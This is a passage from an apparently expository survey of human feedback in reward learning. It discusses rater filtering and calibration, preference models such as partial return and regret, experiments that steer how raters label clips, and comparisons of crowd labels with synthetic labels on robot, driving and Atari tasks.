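$$P(\text{pass} \mid 95\%) = \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{20}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{20-k} \approx 0.92$$

$$P(\text{pass} \mid 70\%) = \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{20}{k}\,0.30^k\,0.70^{20-k} \approx 0.04$$

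where $k$ is the number of mistakes. Before the filter, the crowd's average accuracy is 82.5%. Afterwards it is about 94%, because nearly everyone left belongs to the better half, but no individual rater has improved.

If the gain comes from examples, researchers planning a new project can train whoever they hire. If it comes from the filter, they need a pool of applicants large enough that they can reject many and still have enough who already understand the task.

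The experiment by Yuan and colleagues doesn't cleanly separate the two. They count their revisions of the task descriptions as part of the filtering process, but better descriptions also teach people. Practice is another possible cause, because if the same five workers went through the conditions in order, they had already labelled 200 clips before filtering began.

The researchers were themselves the experts. They wrote the rules, labelled the examples and supplied the reference answers, so the 98% measures how well crowd workers reproduced the researchers' own reading of the task. That is useful if their reading is right, but it would not reveal a mistake in the rules, because raters who followed a bad rule perfectly would also score close to 100%.

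### Can examples teach a standard without fixed rules?

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave raters a harder task in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, which evaluated automated driving planners in unusual traffic scenes. Raters saw a planner's path beside the path an expert driver had taken, and judged whether the planner's path added any threat. They could answer yes, no or not sure. The researchers did not train a reward model on the answers, but the judgement is similar to comparing two clips.

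Sun and colleagues point out that high agreement is easy to get with narrow rules and hard boundaries, and the left-turn rules were of that kind. Sun and colleagues' own raters had to consider every plausible danger, including ones that might develop later. The 2017 protocol did not allow such forecasts. To make them, a rater needs to understand how traffic moves and how a careful driver would respond.

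Five people labelled 151 scenes. Three were researchers on the project, and they agreed with one another more than the two outsiders did. The outsiders had trouble working out how the car would move from a path drawn onto camera images. They lacked knowledge of the environment, or at least of the display, and a clearer definition of "threat" wouldn't have fixed that.

The three researchers had an overlap of 79% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. These two numbers fit together if 79% is the share of scenes on which all three gave the same answer. With only yes and no to choose from, two of the three must still agree on each remaining scene, so an average pair of raters agreed on 86% of scenes. If chance agreement was about 52%, then

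$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.71$$

The researchers were less consistent at first. Only one of them knew the labelling logic and the full list of 32 threat types from the beginning. The other two initially gave noisy labels, closer to those of the outsiders, especially in ambiguous scenes. Sun and colleagues then added more examples to the guidance, showing how to compare a planner's path with the expert's, when a possible future danger should count as a yes, and when to answer "not sure" because nobody could tell why the expert had driven that way. After this, the gap between the researchers shrank substantially.

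This is *calibration training*, in which raters study example cases until they all use the same cutoff. The training mainly changed what raters knew about the goal. Sun and colleagues conclude that raters need examples that define the intended safety standard, but don't need to know how the evaluation system works.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the left turn. Sun and colleagues give no agreement figures from before and after the training, and they had no time to train the two outsiders. The people who improved were researchers on the project, who may have learned from colleagues as well as from the examples. Sun and colleagues plan a standard training stage for future raters, with rounds of calibration and consistency checks.

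Learning when to answer "not sure" can also raise agreement between raters without improving their judgement, because the comparison left out scenes marked that way. Suppose two raters always agree on 80 out of 100 scenes and guess on the other 20. They will agree on about 90 scenes. If training teaches both to answer "not sure" on those 20, their measured agreement rises to 100%. The discarded scenes may be important, as they were in Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening experiment.

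Raters still disagreed about some scenes after the training. In two scenes, some raters thought the road was one-way or saw no oncoming traffic, so a drift to the left looked harmless to them. Two others showed small deviations, one towards traffic cones and one onto a double yellow line, which raters judged harmless or missed because they had not used the magnifier. These errors come from misreading the scene, so more examples of threats might not prevent them.

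Sun and colleagues also included the expert's path in every comparison, which gave raters an example of competent driving in that exact scene without needing a training session. The researchers call this essential for stable labels, although they don't report how raters did without it. An older scoring method for the same scenes doesn't use the expert's path. In one of its cases, the reference path with the top score of 10 doesn't yield to a cyclist, while the expert driver clearly does.

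Language models that can read images also applied the standard poorly. Without further training, two of them were right in 55% and 50% of cases, close to guessing. Two models fine-tuned on the human labels reached 79% and 83%. The test sets were small, but the results fit the idea that the standard is hard to learn from a description and easier to learn from examples.

### What happens when some raters know more than others?

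Even after training, some raters will know more than others. The standard Bradley-Terry model ignores this and treats all labels as if they came from one person. A simple extension gives each rater $i$ a reliability $\beta_i$:

$$P_i(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_i (R_1 - R_2)}}$$

A rater with a high $\beta$ nearly always picks the better clip, and a rater with a $\beta$ of zero flips a coin. Suppose that an expert with a $\beta$ of 2 and a novice with a $\beta$ of 0.5 each provide half of the labels, and the reward model doesn't know which labels came from whom:

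| True difference in reward | Expert picks the better clip | Novice picks the better clip | Average | Difference inferred from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 62% | 75% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 82% | 91% | 2.3 |

The second gap is three times as large as the first but looks only about twice as large. The better clip still ranks higher in both cases, so this kind of inexperience distorts the size of the rewards but not their order.

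A rater who misunderstands the environment does more harm, because the errors all point the same way. If two of three Q*bert raters don't know about the discs, the majority will mark down every clip in which the character escapes on one. Collecting more labels from the same crowd reinforces this error in the reward model. No value of $\beta$ above zero can describe these two raters, since they label most clips reliably but consistently get the escapes wrong.

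*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) addresses specialised feedback, but Yuan and colleagues note that it used synthetic labellers. Researchers can set a synthetic labeller's expertise exactly, but they can't use it to find out which mistakes real beginners make, or how many of those mistakes disappear after ten minutes of play.

The raters in the 2017 study had very different levels of knowledge, but the author and the contractors labelled different robots, so any difference in the results could come from the task as easily as from the rater.

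Check items with expert answers, like those in the left-turn test, are one way to estimate each rater's reliability, but a short check gives only a rough estimate. If a rater gets 16 out of 20 right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Twenty items are enough to catch someone who is guessing, but not to rank the competent raters. A check reveals a specific misunderstanding only if one of the items tests for it, so both of the mistaken Q*bert raters would pass a set without any disc escapes.

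Another approach is to send difficult cases to more experienced people. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this when judging whether AI agents had completed tasks on computers and phones. Raters saw whole runs of up to 100 steps instead of pairs of short clips. Three people judged each run independently, and their verdict was final if they all agreed. Otherwise, two senior reviewers went through the run together and decided, without simply taking the majority's side.

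This has the most experienced people review the runs that the others are unsure about, but it takes a lot of time. The whole process took roughly 800 hours for 1,019 finished runs, or about 47 minutes per run, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for a pair of clips in 2017. Senior reviewers also see a run only when the raters disagree, so they never see one that all three raters misunderstood in the same way.

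## Can training or a reworded question change how raters judge?

Two raters can want the same thing from an agent, understand its world equally well and still label a pair of clips differently. Suppose a delivery van should reach its destination quickly. In the first clip, it drives the wrong way but picks up a few small bonuses. In the second, it drives straight towards the destination but hasn't arrived when the clip ends. A rater who counts what the van gained will choose the first clip, while one who looks at how well it drove will choose the second.

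A learning algorithm relies on an assumed rule, called a preference model, for how raters turn a goal into a choice. If raters follow a different rule, the algorithm misinterprets their labels even when every rater has the right goal in mind. Researchers can respond by changing the preference model or by trying to change how people answer.

### Three rules for comparing clips

*Partial return* is the sum of the rewards earned within a clip. The Bradley-Terry formula uses this sum, and most research assumes that raters compare clips by it.

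Two other rules also depend on what the agent could still achieve. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward the agent can expect from situation $s$ onwards if it makes the best possible decisions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and makes the best possible decisions after that.

*Change in expected return* adds the agent's prospects at the end of the clip and subtracts its prospects at the start:

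$$\Delta = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

*Regret* adds up how far each decision fell short of the best one:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[\, V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \,\right]$$

Either quantity can replace the total in the Bradley-Terry formula, but with regret, the clip with the lower number is more likely to be preferred. If every action has only one possible outcome, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. The values of the states in the middle of the clip then cancel, and regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed, so the two rules can disagree only when some outcomes are random.

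Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), illustrate the rules with a vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and gains 50 points for reaching its goal, which ends the episode. The distances used here are added for illustration. If the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. In clip A it drives away from the goal for three moves and collects two coins, which then disappear. In clip B it drives towards the goal for three moves.

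| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: away from the goal, two coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | −1 + 42 − 45 = −4 | 4 |
| B: towards the goal | −3 | −3 + 48 − 45 = 0 | 0 |

A rater who follows partial return has an 88% chance of picking clip A, while a rater who follows either of the other rules has a 98% chance of picking clip B.

Their other example adds tunnels with random exits and a sheep. A vehicle that hits the sheep loses 50 points and the episode ends. Suppose a tunnel next to the vehicle is equally likely to come out one move from the goal or on the sheep. In clip C the vehicle enters the tunnel and comes out near the goal. In clip D it makes one ordinary move towards the goal.

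| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: tunnel, lucky exit | −1 | −1 + 49 − 45 = 3 | 45 − (−1.5) = 46.5 |
| D: ordinary move | −1 | −1 + 46 − 45 = 0 | 0 |

The clips now tie under partial return, while change in expected return favours the lucky vehicle and regret favours the sensible one.

### Which rule do people follow on their own?

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that raters judge decisions as well as rewards, using an example of two driving clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash by scraping along the wall. The scrape lowers the second clip's reward, but the first clip ends before the crash can lower its reward, so the first has the higher partial return (the sum of rewards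 within the clip). Most people would presumably still choose the second.

The researchers tested the idea with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 points at its destination and lost 50 if it hit a sheep. It also lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 on brick road, and some squares held coins or roadblocks. People recruited online learned the game by playing it, then compared clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 labels from 50 people.

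Regret predicted these labels with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people chose. The difference between regret and partial return is consistent but small, and neither rule predicts individual answers well. Regret is hard to judge in this game because Knox and colleagues designed it so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was not.

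A more direct test compared pairs of clips with the same gap in points earned. People still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (the rank correlations were at least 0.3). Partial return can't explain this because it doesn't account for where the van ends up.

The choice of rule also affected the learned behaviour. With about 20 to 90 labels, a reward model that assumed regret produced near-optimal driving more often than one that assumed partial return. With about 180 labels or more, both always succeeded. However, the researchers had collected a second round of labels specifically to make the partial-return model work, and without those labels it produced driving worse than random moves.

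The 2022 group may have learned part of their preference for regret from the lesson, if it displayed regret during practice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed regret to everyone during practice, under the name "opportunity cost", in a later experiment that followed the 2022 teaching procedure. But people in a later control group saw only their running score, and regret still matched 69% of their labels, against 54% for partial return.

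### The delivery experiments

Knox and colleagues suspected that people could judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the labelling screen could steer them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with the same delivery game. The journal version, published in 2026, added two follow-up experiments.

All subjects learned the point values and played practice maps that introduced one or two features at a time. They then labelled up to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long, and took a comprehension test. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who scored poorly or who ever preferred a clip in which the van hit the sheep. They tested three interventions in separate experiments, each with its own randomly assigned control group, partial-return group and regret group:

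- *Showing.* The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret.
- *Teaching.* People learned to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it.
- *Asking.* Only the wording of the question changed.

The researchers measured how well the labels fitted the target rule by the loss and by the share of labels that matched what the rule predicts when raters make no random errors. They also trained reward models on subsets of the labels and counted how often the resulting policy was near-optimal, meaning it scored at least 90% of the way from random moves to perfect play. They judged the policy results by looking at the curves, without a statistical test.

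| Intervention | Target rule | People (target group / control) | Control labels that match the rule | Target group's labels that match | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 49% | 75% | Better |
| Showing | Regret | 43 / 42 | 56% | 76% | Better |
| Teaching | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 54% | 76% | Worse |
| Teaching | Regret | 10 / 10 | 69% | 75% | Better |
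| Teaching, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60% | 86% | Better |
| Teaching, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 73% | 73% | Better |
| Asking | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 55% | 65% | Better |
| Asking | Regret | 9 / 9 | 70% | 69% | Better |
| Asking, with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 68% | 69% | Better |
| Asking, with random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 66% | 61% | Mixed |

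### Showing people the number

All groups in this experiment answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the displayed number. Their labels still shifted strongly towards agreeing with whichever quantity was on the screen. About a quarter of the labels disagreed with that quantity, so people were not just copying the larger score.

This intervention can't be used in a real project, because calculating the number requires the true reward, which is unknown there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat it as proof that people's choices can be influenced at all.

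The improvement in the learned reward is harder to interpret because the groups labelled different mixes of pairs. A second round of labelling added 25 people to the partial-return group, 22 to the regret group and 8 to the control group. This round used pairs in which one clip ended early, and learning well from partial return in this game requires such pairs. They made up 46% of the partial-return group's data but 21% of the control group's, so some of the improvement may have come from the choice of pairs.

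### Teaching people the rule

In the training for partial return, people first calculated the "score so far" for three clips and received feedback. They then labelled six practice pairs without guidance, studied a worked example and labelled six more with feedback. Finally, the researchers warned them against common mistakes, such as choosing a path because it might score well later, and gave them another six pairs with feedback.

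People in the regret group learned to add the score so far to the "biggest possible score increase" from the end of the clip. Because both clips in a pair started from the same square, the clip with the higher sum always had the lower regret. The session took about half an hour, roughly twice as long as one without this training.

The labels moved significantly towards both rules. But the trained groups also answered different questions from the control group, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment doesn't show how much the practice itself contributed.

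If the extra practice simply taught people the game better, their labels should fit both the regret and partial-return rules better. Partial-return training instead made labels fit regret worse than the control group's did. Regret training made labels fit both rules better, so part of its effect may have come from a better understanding of the game. The comprehension test also suggests this, since it excluded 1 of 11 people in the regret group, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two.

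### Why did partial-return training produce worse driving?

People taught to follow partial return gave labels that closely matched the algorithm's assumption, yet the policies learned from their labels were worse than the policies learned from the control group's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their conclusion that all the training improved the learned reward, but their results contradict this.

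They trace the failure to the choice of clips. Partial return considers only the difference between the clips' total rewards, so when the clips are equally long, a reward of −1 per move and a reward of +1 per move can fit the labels equally well. But because the game ends at the destination, the van should hurry there at −1 per move and drive around forever at +1. Knox and colleagues proved that partial return has this problem in any task where episodes can vary in length, and that regret does not.

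Pairs in which one clip ends early can reveal the difference. The teaching experiment had 72 such pairs out of 500, because the researchers had chosen moves at random to imitate ordinary data collection. When they added 50 program-labelled pairs in which one clip reached the destination early, near-optimal driving became more common for all three groups. The raters had learned the rule well, but the pairs they saw lacked information the algorithm needed.

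Labels from the regret group worked well even when the algorithm wrongly assumed partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mismatch, in which the algorithm learns how far each action falls short of the best available one, rather than the reward. This score can still guide a policy towards good actions, which may explain the result, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test that explanation. Making raters conform to the algorithm's assumption therefore does not guarantee good behaviour, and is not always necessary for it.

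### Does the training carry over to a new game?

In practice, researchers would want to teach the rule in a simple game and then collect labels for the task they care about. In a follow-up experiment, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then labelled clips of a spaceship trying to reach Earth. The spaceship game had different point values, which the researchers also taught them.

Partial-return training carried over to a second game, but regret training did not. The researchers suspect that the regret group was tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a new game. On a seven-point scale, that group found it harder to focus than the partial-return group (2.4 compared with 1.2) and rated their ability to work out the quantity lower (4.6 compared with 6.0). But 2.4 is still on the easy side of the scale, so fatigue may not fully explain the result. The control group's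 labels already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

The regret group's labels nevertheless produced near-optimal policies more often than the control group's. The labels did not fit regret any better, so something else must have caused this, possibly chance.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic. The control groups already did this without instruction, so lighter training might preserve the habit without the effort of calculation.

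### Changing only the question

The cheapest intervention changed one sentence on the labelling screen:

| Group | Question |
|---|---|
| Control | "Which path do you prefer?" |
| Partial return | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" |
| Regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" |

The question about immediate outcomes moved labels significantly towards partial return. The question about decision-making had no clear effect: the loss improved slightly (p = 0.69), but the share of matching labels fell slightly. Labels from both questions led to near-optimal policies more often than labels from the control question.

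Even the significant result comes from nine people per group. The statistical tests treated every label as independent, but labels from the same person tend to be similar. If the correlation between one person's labels is only 0.05, the roughly 435 labels in each group carry about as much information as 126 independent ones. A difference of ten percentage points would then not be statistically significant. The comprehension test also excluded 33 of the 60 participants, so the result applies to the minority who understood the game well.

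The other follow-up experiment added random tunnels to the delivery game, so that regret and change in expected return could rank paths differently. To steer people towards change in expected return, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would consider both the points earned and where the van ended up. The labels moved significantly towards regret, but not significantly towards change in expected return. Perhaps people read "to start with" as asking which path they would choose, and so judged the decision to enter a tunnel rather than where the van came out.

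In the same game, the decision-making question again had no significant effect on the labels. The policies learned from those labels were better than the control group's with larger datasets, and the same or worse with smaller ones.

The researchers had chosen the wording for the original experiment by voting on a shortlist. The tunnel result suggests that researchers cannot reliably guess how raters will read a question, and that a small trial is worth running before putting the question to thousands of people.

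All these experiments used grid games in which people knew the exact point value of every event. Someone labelling a robot's backflip has no points to add up, so the lesson on calculating a "score so far" would not transfer directly. A reworded question can transfer because it needs no arithmetic, but nobody has yet shown that these wordings have the same effect on videos of robots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name robotics as a next step.

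### What might "better things happen" have done in 2017?

The contractors in the 2017 study had to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and consider only what they saw. No experiment has tested this phrase against an alternative, so its effect can only be inferred. It refers to events rather than decisions, which makes it closer to "better immediate outcomes" than to "better decision-making". It also suits the 2017 algorithm, which assumed partial return.

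If the delivery result applies to robots and Atari games, the phrase should have moved labels somewhat towards partial return. One rejected question on the shortlist was even closer to the 2017 rule: "Which path looks better, considering only exactly what happened during the path?"

Other parts of the 2017 protocol probably encouraged raters to look ahead. The "very bad" label for deaths represented points lost after the clip ended, and when Enduro raters gave credit for nearly passing a car, they seem to have been judging what was likely to happen next more than counting what had happened. The control groups in the delivery game also tended to look ahead, so a short phrase may not stop raters from doing so.

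### Does this bend people to fit the algorithm?

Coaching people to give answers that fit the machine's formula can seem to reverse the purpose of reward learning, which is to adapt a machine to what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how raters express their goals, not the goals themselves. Similarly, a form can ask for someone's height in centimetres instead of feet without changing the height being reported.

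Their own survey partly supports this reply. People in the original teaching experiment rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 among people taught regret but only 4.2 among those taught partial return. The partial return group evidently kept their own goal while applying a rule that often conflicted with their idea of a better path. As a result, their labels no longer recorded which clip they thought was better. This does no harm if the algorithm is built for the rule they applied, but anyone who reuses the labels without knowing about the training will misread them.

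The reply also holds only if raters have a goal before anyone asks about it. The delivery game ensured this by teaching everyone the same point values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct a preference while they answer, using whatever the question brings to mind. In their study of language model ratings, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts when they removed the least consistent raters. They accept that preferences are probably stable where one option is clearly better. This presumably includes comparing a robot that walks with one that falls. But raters may not have a stable preference about which of two cars drives more considerately, and a new question could then change the goal itself.

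Whether coaching is acceptable also depends on why the researchers are asking people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters of language models, and the distinction also applies to raters of clips. Raters may stand in for designers who lack the time to label everything. The 2017 contractors had this role, so teaching them the designers' rule is good training. Raters may instead provide independent evidence, for example about which ride passengers find comfortable, and teaching them a rule can then remove the information the researchers wanted. Or they may represent the public and have a right to decide how a system behaves, in which case designers who give them a formula are making that decision themselves.

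A more practical objection concerns regret itself. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, point out that raters may not know the best possible policy, in which case they can't judge how far a clip falls short of it. Their learning method assumes instead that raters estimate how well the policy on the screen will do after the clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a similar rule, called bootstrapped return:

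$$\sum_t r_t + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here $V$ is the rater's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The Q*bert rater who doesn't know about the discs underestimates what will follow a safe escape, and so marks it down. An algorithm that assumes partial return would treat this label as evidence about the goal, when it is evidence about what the rater believes.

Changing the assumed rule in this way avoids coaching raters, but the algorithm then has to estimate more from the same labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that future work could also collect separate sets of labels under different rules. Labels based on partial return would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while labels based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

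## How well do human labels match the intended goal?

Researchers cannot check a rater's answers directly against the intended goal of a task. On benchmark tasks, they usually use the programmed reward as a stand-in for the goal. They train one agent on human labels and another on synthetic labels computed from that reward, then compare the two. Most of them also score the finished policies by the same reward, which favours the synthetic labels.

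### How many synthetic labels is a human label worth?

Christiano and colleagues trained each robot on 700 human labels and, in separate runs, on 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. The result works like an exchange rate: depending on the task, 700 human labels were worth between 350 and 700 synthetic ones. (On the Ant, with its upright rule, they were worth more.)

For most of the games, 5,500 human labels often gave results about as good as those from 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer. The difference of 2,200 labels is about two hours of work at the contractors' pace.

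Christiano and colleagues suspected three causes:

- Raters made mistakes.
- Different contractors labelled the same run by different standards.
- Contractors worked at an uneven pace, so too many labels came from a narrow range of the agent's behaviour.

They did not test any of these causes separately. They could have imitated the first by reversing some synthetic labels at random, and isolated the third by releasing synthetic labels on the contractors' actual timetable. Each human result is a single run, so the overall pattern across the games is better evidence than any one curve.

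### What happened when 50 people judged every pair?

Metcalf and colleagues, a team at Apple, made a much more detailed comparison. They used a simulated two-legged figure and three tasks: standing, walking and running. For each task, the experiment went as follows:

1. The agent moved at random for 1,000 steps and then explored without a goal for 9,000.
2. The system picked 200 pairs of clips on which its reward models disagreed. It did this ten times, every 20,000 steps, with the last round at step 190,000.
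3. Fifty people judged each pair, with the same four possible answers as in 2017. The majority answer became the label, and the researchers discarded pairs on which the majority could not tell.
4. The reward model trained on 100 of the remaining pairs from each round, or 1,000 per task.
5. The agent carried on training until step 500,000, with no new labels after step 190,000.

The 2,033 raters lived in 46 countries and gave about 280,000 answers. They averaged 138 answers each, but one person gave 1,897. For the walking task, they read the instructions that Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017. The researchers wrote similar instructions for the other two tasks.

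In the first round, the agents had not yet learned anything about their tasks, so the same 200 pairs served for all three. The researchers discarded 27 of them, the most in any round. They then trained policies for 20,000 steps on the labels for the remaining pairs:

| Task | Majority label matches synthetic label | Normalised return, human labels | Normalised return, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
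| Standing | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walking | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Running | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Human labels gave better policies than synthetic labels on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to people labelling some comparisons as ties. The synthetic labeller always picked a winner, however small the difference in reward, and such forced choices may train the reward model to give weight to trivial differences.

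For most of these pairs, the 50 votes showed only a weak preference. The reward model never received that information, because a narrow win and a unanimous vote produced the same label. People's uncertainty could therefore have helped only through the pairs that the majority called ties.

The score of 1.01 for running is less impressive than it looks, because probably neither agent could run yet. Running takes a long time to learn, and the agent trained on the programmed reward had practised no longer than the other agent.

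### Why did the human-trained policies fall behind?

The early lead did not last. These are the average normalised returns while people were still labelling and after they had stopped:

| Stage of training | Labels | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to step 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
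| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human and synthetic labels did equally well over the whole labelling period, and their results differed only after the last round. The policies trained on human labels did not get worse, but the standing policy trained on them almost stopped improving, while the one trained on synthetic labels came close to a perfect score.

After labelling stops, the agent keeps finding new behaviour and depends on the reward model to score it correctly. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people were less able than the synthetic labeller to guide the agent once its behaviour was close to the target, and that the reward model learned from people's labels therefore generalised less well.

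The puzzle is that agreement between raters rose over the same ten rounds, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45. A simplified case shows how large this change is. Suppose that raters have only two answers, both equally common overall, and that a share $p$ of them sides with the majority on every pair. Then

$$\kappa = (2p - 1)^2$$

A kappa of 0.1 means that 66% of raters side with the majority, and a kappa of 0.45 means that 84% do.

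Metcalf and colleagues describe this change in two ways that seem to conflict. They list as a finding that labelling becomes harder for people as the behaviour approaches the target, but in their analysis of the votes it seems to become easier, because one clip is more often clearly better. Both could be true if people found it easier to pick the clip that others would pick, but harder to pick the one that the programmed reward favours.

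The standing task fits this explanation. By the eighth round, raters agreed strongly on most of the standing pairs, but not on most of the walking or running pairs. Clear preferences steadily replaced ties for standing, while for walking and running, ties were still about as common as preferences in the last round. Yet over all of training, standing labels matched the synthetic labels least, and the standing policies had the largest gap in the end. The raters seem to have shared an idea of good standing that differed from the programmed one. Their idea was not necessarily worse, because the return is calculated from the reward they disagreed with.

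In the walking task, the figure trained on human labels runs instead of walking, with both feet off the ground at once. The 2017 instructions for the Walker don't mention gait, so a rater who preferred the running figure was following them correctly.

### Does agreement identify the best labels?

If agreement were a sign of quality, a reward model should learn more from the pairs that raters agreed on. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with the 173 usable pairs from the first round. They trained policies on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random:

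| Task | Highest agreement | Random | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Walking | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Running | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst policies on every task. But the pairs with the highest agreement did worse than randomly chosen pairs for standing and walking, and their small lead for running was within the normal variation between runs. The test covers only the first round, so it does not show whether choosing pairs by agreement would have helped in the later rounds, just before the gap opened.

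To make sense of this result, we need to separate agreement from correctness and from usefulness.

Agreement is whether raters give the same answer, and correctness is whether that answer fits the goal. Suppose 50 raters judge each pair independently, with the same two answers as before:

| Chance that each rater is right | Kappa | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 92% |
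| 90% | 0.64 | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 0.64 | Nearly 0% |

When each rater is right 60% of the time, raters agree only slightly more often than chance, but their mistakes cancel out and the majority is usually right. This may be why the first-round labels worked well despite a kappa of about 0.1. Most projects use one rater per pair, which would have made these labels much noisier.

Raters who are right only 10% of the time have the same kappa as raters who are right 90% of the time. The less accurate raters share a misunderstanding, like the Q*bert players who don't know about the discs.

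A label's usefulness is how much it improves the reward model, which depends on what the model already predicts. If the model predicts equal total rewards for two clips, a label pushes the totals apart with a strength of 0.5. If the model already puts the better clip ahead by 5, a correct label pushes with a strength of only 0.007. For example, everyone correctly agrees that a standing figure is better than one lying on its back, but after a few dozen such labels, another one hardly improves the model.

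Choosing pairs by agreement favours these obvious comparisons and leaves out ties and close calls, which probably explains why choosing them at random did better on average. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment, too, the pairs that raters could not decide were the ones most needed to train the reward model.

### Do other studies find the same gap?

Yuan and colleagues compared crowd labels with synthetic ones on recorded robot behaviour, using scores on which 0 is random movement and 100 is expert performance. They tried three learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) and two kinds of reward model. One was a simple network that scores each moment on its own. The other was a transformer, which takes account of earlier moments and can give some moments more weight than others. These are the averages over nine sets of recordings of walking, hopping and running robots:

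| Algorithm | Reward model | Crowd labels | Synthetic labels | Programmed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple | 73 | 74 | 82 |
| IQL | Transformer | 69 | 70 | 82 |
| CQL | Simple | 50 | 51 | 78 |
| CQL | Transformer | 56 | 52 | 78 |
| TD3BC | Simple | 52 | 75 | 76 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 72 | 63 | 76 |

With IQL, the source of the labels made almost no difference to the policy's score. With TD3BC, policies trained on crowd labels scored 23 points lower or 8 points higher than those trained on synthetic labels, depending on the reward model. Results on single datasets varied even more. On one set of Hopper recordings, IQL with crowd labels scored 87 when the reward model was the simple network, but 23 when it was the transformer. Each result averages only three runs, so some of this variation is chance. Even so, a policy's score is weak evidence of label quality unless one also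 knows how the policy was trained.

IQL gave similar results on the other robot tasks. For a four-legged robot navigating a maze, it scored 56 with crowd labels under both reward models, compared with 58 and 59 with synthetic labels. For a robot hand using objects such as a pen and a hammer, it scored 49 and 54 with crowd labels, compared with 53 and 55 with synthetic labels.

In games, crowd labels came out ahead in all five cases, but most of the differences were tiny:

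| Game | Crowd labels | Synthetic labels | Game's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 64.5 | 62.4 | 78.2 |
| Breakout | 33.5 | 3.0 | 79.9 |
| Enduro | 191.5 | 189.5 | 196.9 |
| Pong | 18.6 | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| Q*bert | 11,302 | 8,171 | 11,013 |

The Boxing, Enduro and Pong results are well within the variation between runs. Breakout stands out because the crowd was told to prefer the clip with more points, which is the same rule the synthetic labeller uses. One possible reason is that many two-second Breakout clips contain no points. Christiano and colleagues noticed that both clips in a pair often scored zero in the games they used, and their synthetic labeller then recorded a tie. A person can still see that one player returned the ball and the other missed it.

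Crowd labels also did better on average in the driving tasks. Yuan and colleagues describe the crowd-trained policies as more cautious and better at following traffic rules.

The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward model matters more for human labels than for synthetic ones:

| Task | Reward model | Human labels | Synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and hopping | Simple | 62 | 80 |
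| Walking and hopping | Preference Transformer | 84 | 80 |
| Maze | Simple | 20 | 26 |
| Maze | Preference Transformer | 49 | 50 |

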